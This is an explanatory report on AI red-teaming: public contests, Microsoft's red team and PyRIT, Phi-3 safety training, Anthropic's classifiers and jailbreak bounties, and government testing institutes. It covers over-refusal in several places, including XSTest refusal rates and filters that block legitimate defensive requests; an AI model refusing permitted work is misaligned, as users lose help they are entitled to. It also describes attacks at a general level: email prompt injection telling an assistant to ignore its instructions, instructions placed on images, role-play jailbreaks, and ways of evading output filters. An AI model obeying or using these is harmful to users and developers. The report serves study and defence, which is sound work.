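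AI Village ran a follow-up at DEF CON in 2024 that was meant to improve on the 2023 challenge. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants attacked a single model, OLMo, and prepared 200 "flaw reports" about behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found this event "less flashy and more procedural" than the previous year's. Judges assessed every report by hand, though they still had to make subjective decisions about what counted as harm. A report about one known model, checked against the model's documentation, is much easier to act on than an unlabelled conversation.

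### Whose interests do these events serve?

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" Their study for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events.

Singh and colleagues found that public red-teaming events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. A contestant at DEF CON could show that a chatbot would pose as a therapist, but had no say in whether anyone should build a chatbot that lonely people would use as a therapist. They see this as an imbalance of power. They want red-teaming to begin early in development, to start from people's everyday experience of harm, and to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it.

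They also credit the events with teaching people how these systems fail. This is useful even if no company fixes the flaws, because someone who has gotten a chatbot to produce a false claim is likely to trust the next chatbot a little less.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, are more optimistic. They argue that an exercise run with a public body serves the public interest better and helps civil society keep a say in how AI develops. Their own CAMLIS exercise fits this argument awkwardly, because the public still hasn't seen the report, although the exercise had a government partner and members of the public did the work.

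### Consent, pay and disturbing material

Contests usually pay for success, not for time. The 2024 DEF CON event paid out $7,400, or about $15 per participant. Gray Swan (2025) ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. This is cheap for the organisers, and many contestants enjoy it. But someone who spends a weekend establishing that a safeguard holds may get nothing, even though the finding is useful.

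The work can also be unpleasant. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming differs from content moderation because testers help create the harmful material. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to adopt a white supremacist's point of view and vocabulary. In earlier interviews, red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

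Pendse and colleagues argue partly by analogy with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real and still showed physical signs of stress. The effect was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to what most red-teamers do. They also note that people who red-teamed for Anthropic felt positively about the tasks. Red-teaming does harm some testers, but nobody seems to know how common this is. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) likewise describes research on red-teamers' mental health as limited.

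That study deals with the hardest case, in which people test a model for stereotypes about their own group. They can recognise insults that others miss, but to find them they have to prompt the model to produce insults about that group.

Consent therefore has to include the freedom to leave. *Going PLACES* describes an exercise with students. Before recruitment, the organisers told the students and their faculty supervisors that anyone could leave at any time without consequences, and they repeated this when the work began. They also advised students to work in short stretches, take frequent breaks and talk to one another. A student may still find it hard to leave a project that a professor supervises.

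Confidentiality agreements make it harder for some testers to talk about their work, a difficulty that Pendse and colleagues count among the strains of the job. Many testers are also not regular employees, so they may have no health insurance to pay for a therapist.

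## Microsoft's product red team: recording a finding and getting it fixed

The public contests produced many findings but little evidence that anyone fixed the faults. Microsoft's AI Red Team is better placed to get faults fixed because its testers work for the same company as the engineers who build the products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works and recounts five of its cases.

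### Who attacks and who repairs

Microsoft set up the team in 2018, mainly to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fooled the machine-learning models of the time. Generative AI then greatly increased the number of products it had to test. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45 per cent of these, models 24 per cent, plugins 16 per cent and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15 per cent, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

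Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the red team probably attacks only a small share of what Microsoft releases.

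The team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define harmful content. It brings in specialists in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity when neither its own members nor a language model can judge an answer. In 2026 Microsoft also launched an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents the alliance as a way to identify emerging risks and argues that no single internal team can fully supply the expertise, languages and regional knowledge that the work needs.

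The red team only finds faults. Product teams fix them and have the resources to do so. This keeps the testers from judging their own repairs, but it also means that a fault stays unfixed until another team acts on the finding. An engineer who wasn't there for the attack must therefore be able to understand it, repeat it and see why it matters.

### How the team describes an attack

The team breaks every attack down into a system, an actor, a technique, a weakness and an impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link.

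The system is the email assistant, the actor is the scammer, and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate the developer's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal the user's data.

The team's record of the technique also includes the stages of the attack and the exact steps to reproduce it. Where possible, the team uses names from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks from the research organisation MITRE, so that a security engineer who has never worked on AI will recognise some of the vocabulary.

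The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. In one case the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into harmful content by accident than when an attacker deliberately gets a system to produce the same content. This seems right, since the attacker wanted the content and may have other ways to get it.

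### Why it attacks whole products

One of the clearest faults the team found was in a generative AI application for processing video, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. By uploading a specially made video file, an attacker could make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders shouldn't reach, and possibly gain further privileges. The product team removed the vulnerability by installing a secure version of FFmpeg. They also moved FFmpeg into an isolated environment with no access to network resources, which limits the damage if someone finds another vulnerability.

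Questioning the language model would not have revealed this fault, and testing the model alone can also miss attacks that combine several weaknesses. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then hid instructions in content the system would read, which got it to write a script that ran those functions. The testers used this script to extract private user data.

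Testing only the model can also exaggerate a danger, because a filter elsewhere in the product may block the attack. The same model can be fairly harmless in a creative writing tool but dangerous in one that summarises patient records.

In a second case, the testers attacked a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they placed the same instructions on top of an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training. They report a repair for only one of their five cases, the video application. Microsoft may well have fixed the others without publishing it, but it is also much easier to install a new version of FFmpeg than to correct a model's training.

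### PyRIT, the team's attack tool

The team automates much of its work with PyRIT, a free software tool. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes its six components in detail. Datasets supply the prompts, converters change their form, targets pass them to the system under attack, and scorers judge the replies. Orchestrators combine these into an attack, which may be a single message or a long conversation led by another language model. Memory, the sixth component, saves everything.

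Memory matters most for recording a finding. A converter might translate a prompt, encode it or replace some letters with numbers. Memory keeps both the original and the altered version, so an engineer can read what the tester meant and resend exactly what the model received.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten levels of difficulty. An attacker built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all four levels they tried. The published transcripts show some scoring errors. In one, the password was COCOLOCO, but the chatbot wrote COLOLOCO and the scorer recorded a success. In another, the scorer accepted a mere list of letters that appear in the password. These errors hardly matter in a game, but a scorer that overlooks one wrong character would be too unreliable to check medicine doses.

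Bullwinkel and colleagues find that automated scoring works well enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity. Microsoft still maintains PyRIT and released a version in September 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

### A complete record of one finding

Besides a description of the attack, a product team needs to know the number of attempts, the severity and who is responsible for the fix. Microsoft's published scheme has no fields for these, so the table adds them to a record for the hypothetical chatbot that answers questions about medicines, which sometimes mistook a child's weight in pounds for kilograms.

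| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Medicines chatbot, test build 14 |
| Settings | Customer chat window, standard safeguards on, a new conversation for each try |
| Actor | Tired parent with no harmful intent |
| Conversation | The tester asked how much fever medicine to give a girl who is "40lb". The chatbot answered 600 mg. At 15 mg per kilogram, the correct dose is about 270 mg. Full text attached. |
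| Tries and failures | 20 tries, 7 wrong doses |
| Suspected weakness | The chatbot sometimes ignores the unit of weight |
| Severity and reason | High. A parent could trigger the error by accident, and 2.2 times the correct dose could harm a child. |
| Owner | A named engineer on the dosing team, with a deadline before release |
| Fix | Convert and restate the weight before giving a dose; add a filter that checks each answer |
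| Retest | Build 15: no wrong doses in 200 tries with pounds. The error returns with stones, and the filter blocks some correct adult doses. |
| Status | Open. Release for adults only after a second round of repairs. |

Suppose the pharmacist had written only that the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a 40-pound child. An engineer who tried the question once would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing a correct answer. Even after three tries, there would be a 27 per cent chance that every answer had been correct, in which case the engineer might reasonably close the report.

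The exact wording matters just as much. If the pharmacist had converted the weight and reported a wrong dose for an 18-kilogram child, the engineer would type the weight in kilograms and never see the error. If the report left out the version and settings, the engineer might test a newer build whose filter catches this answer, and conclude that the calculation was fine.

Testers can easily leave out the suspected weakness because it is partly a guess. But including it helps the engineer consider units in general, and gives someone a reason to test stones as well. If the record mentioned only pounds, the engineer might write a fix that didn't work for other units.

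If the finding has no named owner, the dosing team might assume that the language model's supplier will deal with the problem, while the supplier regards it as a fault in the application. The retest needs its own count, because five tries in a row would all come out correct about 12 per cent of the time even if nothing had been fixed. It also needs some harmless questions, or nobody will notice if the filter blocks correct doses for adults.

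The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a community project on software security, sets out eight phases that end with reporting and remediation. It emphasises findings that others can reproduce.

### Break, fix and break again: the Phi-3 models

The engineers could give the chatbot a rule for converting pounds, but a model that writes hate speech needs more training. Microsoft's best published example of such training is Phi-3, a family of small language models from April 2024. Anyone can download these models, so Microsoft can't rely on filters in its own products to catch bad answers. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) call the method a "break-fix" cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*.

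Engineers assembled examples of requests and suitable answers. They took some from public collections, often improving the answers with GPT-4, and wrote others to address specific problems the red team had reported. They then trained the model using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour the better answer in a pair. They mixed the safety examples with ordinary ones and ran benchmarks to choose which versions to red-team.

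The red team attacked those versions and reported its findings, the engineers prepared new training examples, and the cycle began again. The team spent six weeks on this, covering 15 categories of harm with more than a thousand prompts. For the text models, testers played two kinds of adversary, one who simply asked for harmful content and one who used well-known jailbreaks and encodings. In both roles, they tried single messages and longer conversations. The testers used PyRIT for much of the work, but they checked its scores by hand and corrected them where necessary.

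The red team worked independently of the engineers who trained the model, and the team's categories of harm didn't necessarily match those in the training data. This was sensible because engineers who know exactly what a test covers can train a model to pass it without making the model much safer.

After several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content on average. But the prompts for this comparison came from the red team, whose findings had also guided the training, so some of the improvement may be specific to those attacks. A comparison using fresh attacks would have been more convincing. Harmful answers were surely much rarer in ordinary use, both before and after the training, because the testers had designed their prompts to draw them out.

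The loss in usefulness is harder to establish. Haider and colleagues used the XSTest benchmark, which has 200 requests that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer, on subjects such as definitions and historical events.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
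| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused 66 of the 250 harmless requests, which would be very annoying in a real product. There are no figures from before the cycle, so the results don't show how many of these refusals it caused. Haider and colleagues point to a general trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The trade-off needn't be so steep, since Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many harmless ones. Haider and colleagues describe this as slightly better performance, which seems to understate the difference.

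### What Microsoft has published since

Microsoft announced the next models, Phi-3.5, in August 2024. Fluent speakers tested one of them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages, even though Microsoft had done the safety training only in English. In longer conversations that drew it into playing a role, it still produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language. Haider and colleagues don't report a fix for this.

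The red team had two weeks to test Phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says in one paragraph that the testers found several risky behaviours and the developers dealt with them through further rounds of training, but it doesn't name the behaviours or give before-and-after figures. The testers also used a program to find strings of characters that got past Phi-3-medium's safeguards, but these strings didn't work on Phi-4.

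In 2026, Microsoft published short accounts of newer systems that act on a user's behalf. For Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites, staff listed the risks of prompt injection and privacy breaches, staged realistic attacks and added several layers of safeguards. Microsoft then launched it as a preview with user controls and a way to collect feedback.

Microsoft has also built RAMPART, which turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief US. This should make it harder for an old fault to return unnoticed in a later version. Before release, Microsoft also checks centrally that product teams have dealt with the risks appropriately. This matters because a product team under pressure to launch has a reason to play down a finding.

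### Findings that go nowhere

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that the pressure can be severe. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. The participants included company testers, contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. The first two interviews were used to refine the questions, and the other 15, which averaged 46 minutes, formed the main study.

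All 15 described late testing. Eleven said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed launch date. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

Another tester worked on weather prediction software. The team paused the sensors that fed the AI system and got it to produce invented weather disasters. Managers at first thought these might make entertaining social media posts, but once they understood the implications, they became furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design. A perfect written record would not have helped much, because the managers understood the finding and didn't want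 it.

Some companies avoided such conflicts by looking only for faults they expected a regulator to punish. One tester checked whether a chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a government-approved list. An engineer at an online shopping company said it didn't want to be the worst in its industry on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant. A manager at another company told testers to skip attacks already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed those faults, so testers who followed the instruction wouldn't find out if any remained.

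Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another case, four part-time interns made up the whole red team.

This is a small study, and Ren and colleagues found some participants through other participants, so it can't show how common these problems are, even in China. More than half of those interviewed had been red-teaming for less than a year. The accounts are also one-sided, since a manager might remember the same argument differently. But the incentives behind these problems exist outside China too. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when the design is still easy to change.

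### Dividing the duties

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should adopt the practices of computer security, which has dealt with reluctant hosts (the organisations that own the systems) for decades, starting with written rules of engagement. The host and the red team agree in advance on the scope, the likely attackers, the limits of the test and the form of the results. The paper cites an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, which found none that reported this preparatory stage.

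Under their proposal, the red team has to stay within the agreed limits, demonstrate each fault and argue fairly for how serious it is. The host has to work with the red team on repairs, protect people who test in good faith from legal action, and allow publication after a grace period. The two sides settle beforehand who will notify other affected companies, because different models can share a fault. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting training data, which researchers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

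The right to publish is probably the most powerful part of the proposal, because a host that ignores a finding knows the public will eventually hear about it. By contrast, OpenAI's contract excerpts require an outside assessor to get the company's written approval before publishing. An in-house team like Microsoft's is employed by the host, so its members can't easily publish a fault the company has chosen to leave in place. They depend on managers outside the product team who are willing to delay a release.

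Sinha and colleagues argue that these rules fit AI, though some people object that it differs too much from ordinary software. Their reason is that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether or not that route involves AI, as Microsoft's testers also found. They accept that many faults in AI models have no known complete fix. For these, they suggest recording the general type of fault separately from each example, so that fixing one example doesn't close the record for the whole type.

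Prompt injection is a fault of this kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it receives along with that text. The owner of such a finding can still restrict what the model reads and does, as the video team did when it cut FFmpeg off from the network.

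## Anthropic: using attacks to train models and build filters

Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models on what its own red team had found. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a larger experiment of this kind in 2022, with attackers who were mostly ordinary online workers. It has since also used attacks to build filters, and has paid several groups to try to break the filters.

### 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers

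For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant on topics they chose and tried to make it "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn the assistant gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad answer and recorded which answer was worse.

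The assistant ran on one of 12 models, and the workers didn't know which. There were four kinds of model, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

| Kind of model | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that had seen one example of a conversation |
| Prompted | The same model after 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant |
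| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful |
| Reinforcement learning | Training had adjusted the model to write answers that the scoring model rated highly |

Ganguli and colleagues measured harm in two ways. Workers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and by this measure about 35 per cent worked. The scoring model rated every answer for harmlessness, and each attack was given the score of the worst answer in the conversation.

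Three reviewers then reread each of 1,000 attacks, and they often disagreed about which had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is about what guessing would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were simplified to success or failure, and to 0.55 without the attacker's rating.

Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack at every size, apparently because they avoided answering questions. The reinforcement learning models got harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they were as hard to attack as the rejection sampling models. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, although earlier tests with fixed prompts had made them look safer. People who could adapt their questions probably found failures that the fixed prompts had missed.

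The result for reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks because those models were trained to get high scores from the same scoring model later used to evaluate them. Larger models were not clearly harder to attack according to the workers' own ratings.

The dataset also has weaknesses. About 50 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some kept reusing one template for insults. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, and they weren't sure whether workers who asked for bomb-making instructions could judge the answers.

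Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues reasoned that other researchers could use them to study failures and build filters, and that few could afford to collect their own, since paying the workers alone had cost at least $60,000. They also saw risks: someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model, the attacks might work on products already in use, and people could publicise the nastiest examples. The team consulted academics and staff at three other companies, who mostly favoured release, but the team would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum.

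### How an attack teaches a model to refuse

The pairs of answers are the most useful part of the data for training. Anthropic used them to train the scoring model to predict which of two answers a worker would find less harmful. In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many prompts, the scoring model rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, a refusal scores better than instructions, so the assistant learns to refuse that request and, ideally, similar ones that no worker typed.

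A model could get a high harmlessness score by refusing everything, so Anthropic also collected ratings of helpfulness and trained the scoring model on both.

This kind of training reduces harmful answers, but even the models that were hardest to attack gave some. Anthropic therefore added separate filters.

### Filters built from a written list

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The work starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and common medicines. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are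 allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests and answers for the entries on both the allowed and forbidden parts of the list. Software then translates them, rewords them and puts them into the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Each example starts from an entry on the list, so Anthropic already knows whether it is allowed or forbidden, and nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand.

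Anthropic trained two filters on this material. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer while Claude is writing it and can cut it off. If a new danger appears, staff can add it to the list and generate new examples.

### Two months of attacks, then seven days

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The testers got ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. The top prize was $15,000.

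An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reported attacks got the model to answer all ten questions, though nine got it to answer more than six. The testers spent at least 3,000 hours, and probably about 4,700. Many of the best attacks exploited the automatic grading, for example by producing very long answers that scored points but would be of little use to a criminal.

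One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error. The filter had correctly flagged the answer, but the system kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or word fragments) to the tester. As with Microsoft's video application, testing only the AI component would not have revealed the fault.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. As an illustration, they assume that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker can ask again, may already know some of the steps, and could use one jailbreak for the first half and another for the rest.

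The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for any usable product. Anthropic greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. It tested the new version, which covered only chemical weapons, with 10,000 machine-generated attacks. Without filters, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded; with them, 4.4 per cent did. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7 per cent. When the improved method covered the prototype's full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, so covering only chemical weapons probably accounts for part of the improvement.

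In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. 339 people got past at least one of the eight questions, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

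Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but could have repaired them in a live service. Both points are reasonable, though an attacker with some training in chemistry could judge many of the answers without a laboratory.

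### What changed after each round

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next published version. Further attacks on the old design had revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it would pass a filter that checked the answer without the question. Such attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another.

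Anthropic first replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This was safer but needed 50 per cent more computing. It then added a small filter that checked all traffic first and passed only about a tenth of it to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a simple calculation on the activity inside Claude as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing because Claude has already done most of the work. It also tends to make different mistakes from the separate filter, so the two work better together than either does alone.

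Paid testers attacked all four systems. A high-risk finding is an attack that got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Live requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
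| Small filter, then larger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are very large, and refusals are now rare enough that most users will never notice them. The evidence that the last system is the safest is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, but they would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate, so there was probably a real improvement at some point after the first system. However, Anthropic changed half the questions and raised the top prize to $35,000 for the last two systems, which makes this comparison less reliable.

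Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. The paid testers hadn't found one for the third system either. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. (The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also attacked versions of these filters.)

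### What a clean result proves

If an attack has a chance p of working on each try, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A safeguard that stops the attack 99 times out of 100 is therefore a poor defence against someone who can keep trying, because 100 tries give a 63 per cent chance of success.

The 3/n limit that applied to the medicines chatbot after its clean retest comes from the same formula. It is approximately the value of p at which the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, is 5 per cent.

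After 300 tries that all fail, the chance that a single try succeeds could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who made 300, as many as the testers, would have a 95 per cent chance. A clean result is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried far more often than attackers will, or far more skilfully.

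Both formulas assume that tries are independent and that p stays the same, and neither assumption is true of red-teaming. One person's thousand prompts may all be variations on one bad idea, so dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives much too low a figure. Counting people may be more sensible. None of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak in the prototype, which means that up to 1.6 per cent of similar people might still be able to find one. In the public demonstration, 1 of 339 people found one, or 0.3 per cent. The two results are consistent, although the filters and the people were different.

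Attackers also learn from their failures, so p rises as they continue. This may be why the demonstration held for five days and then failed four times in the next two days. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Anthropic has since shown that finding few jailbreaks can be weak evidence that a filter is secure. In one bounty programme for its biological weapons filters, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic then compared human testers with Anvil, an automated attacker built on Claude. Within 48 hours, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, according to Radar Digital's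 *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

The 430 hours measured only what those people could find, and the filters were weaker than that suggested. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to match all its bounty participants combined by January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on October 6. This helps a developer that can attack its own filters before release, but outsiders with a strong model might build something similar.

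### Filters in daily use

Anthropic's filters now also cover cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals often do the same things. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a list that sorts requests into four categories instead of two. The filters should block clearly harmful requests, such as those for ransomware, and for now also requests for penetration testing, which is legitimate but looks just like an attack. They should allow routine work such as debugging. The fourth category contains requests that help defenders more than attackers, and the filters block many of these as a "safety margin".

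Outside reports still lead to changes. Anthropic (2026) explained that after someone reported a way past Fable 5's filters, the company trained an improved filter to block it, even though the method had allowed only routine defensive work. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that blocks far fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic has also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A record of a finding therefore needs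 a date next to its severity.

Real misuse can improve filters too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it answers. The method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used the results to improve its other filters.

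A filter protects only the conversations it runs on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Testers attacking the filters would not have discovered this.

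## Government testers before release: the US and UK institutes

Staff from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also attacked Anthropic's filters. Both institutes test the most advanced models, often before release, and rely on developers agreeing to give them access.

### What a government can add

A hired physicist may not know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret, and one who does isn't free to tell a company. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, and with US national laboratories. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the resulting filter, which already screens conversations with Claude for nuclear misuse.

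Governments also employ intelligence analysts and people who study how real attackers work. Government testers are publicly funded, so they don't risk losing a contract if they write a harsh report. That risk was one of the worries about the outside experts OpenAI pays. But government testers still need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and they answer to politicians.

### From the 2024 agreements to CAISSI

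Britain set up its institute after the first global AI safety summit in 2023. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The memoranda gave the institute access to new models before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

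The two institutes together tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published the results in late 2024. These tests mostly measured what the models could do in biology, cybersecurity and software development, so only part of the work was red-teaming in the narrow sense.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every leading developer. The institutes chose to publish the joint tests, but the agreements didn't guarantee that they would publish later ones.

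In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A later update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes a shift from safety towards American leadership in standards, national security and innovation, though the centre kept studying cybersecurity and biological risks. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, a name that appears to draw on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

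### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The most detailed public accounts of government red-teaming appeared on September 12, 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described its work with both institutes.

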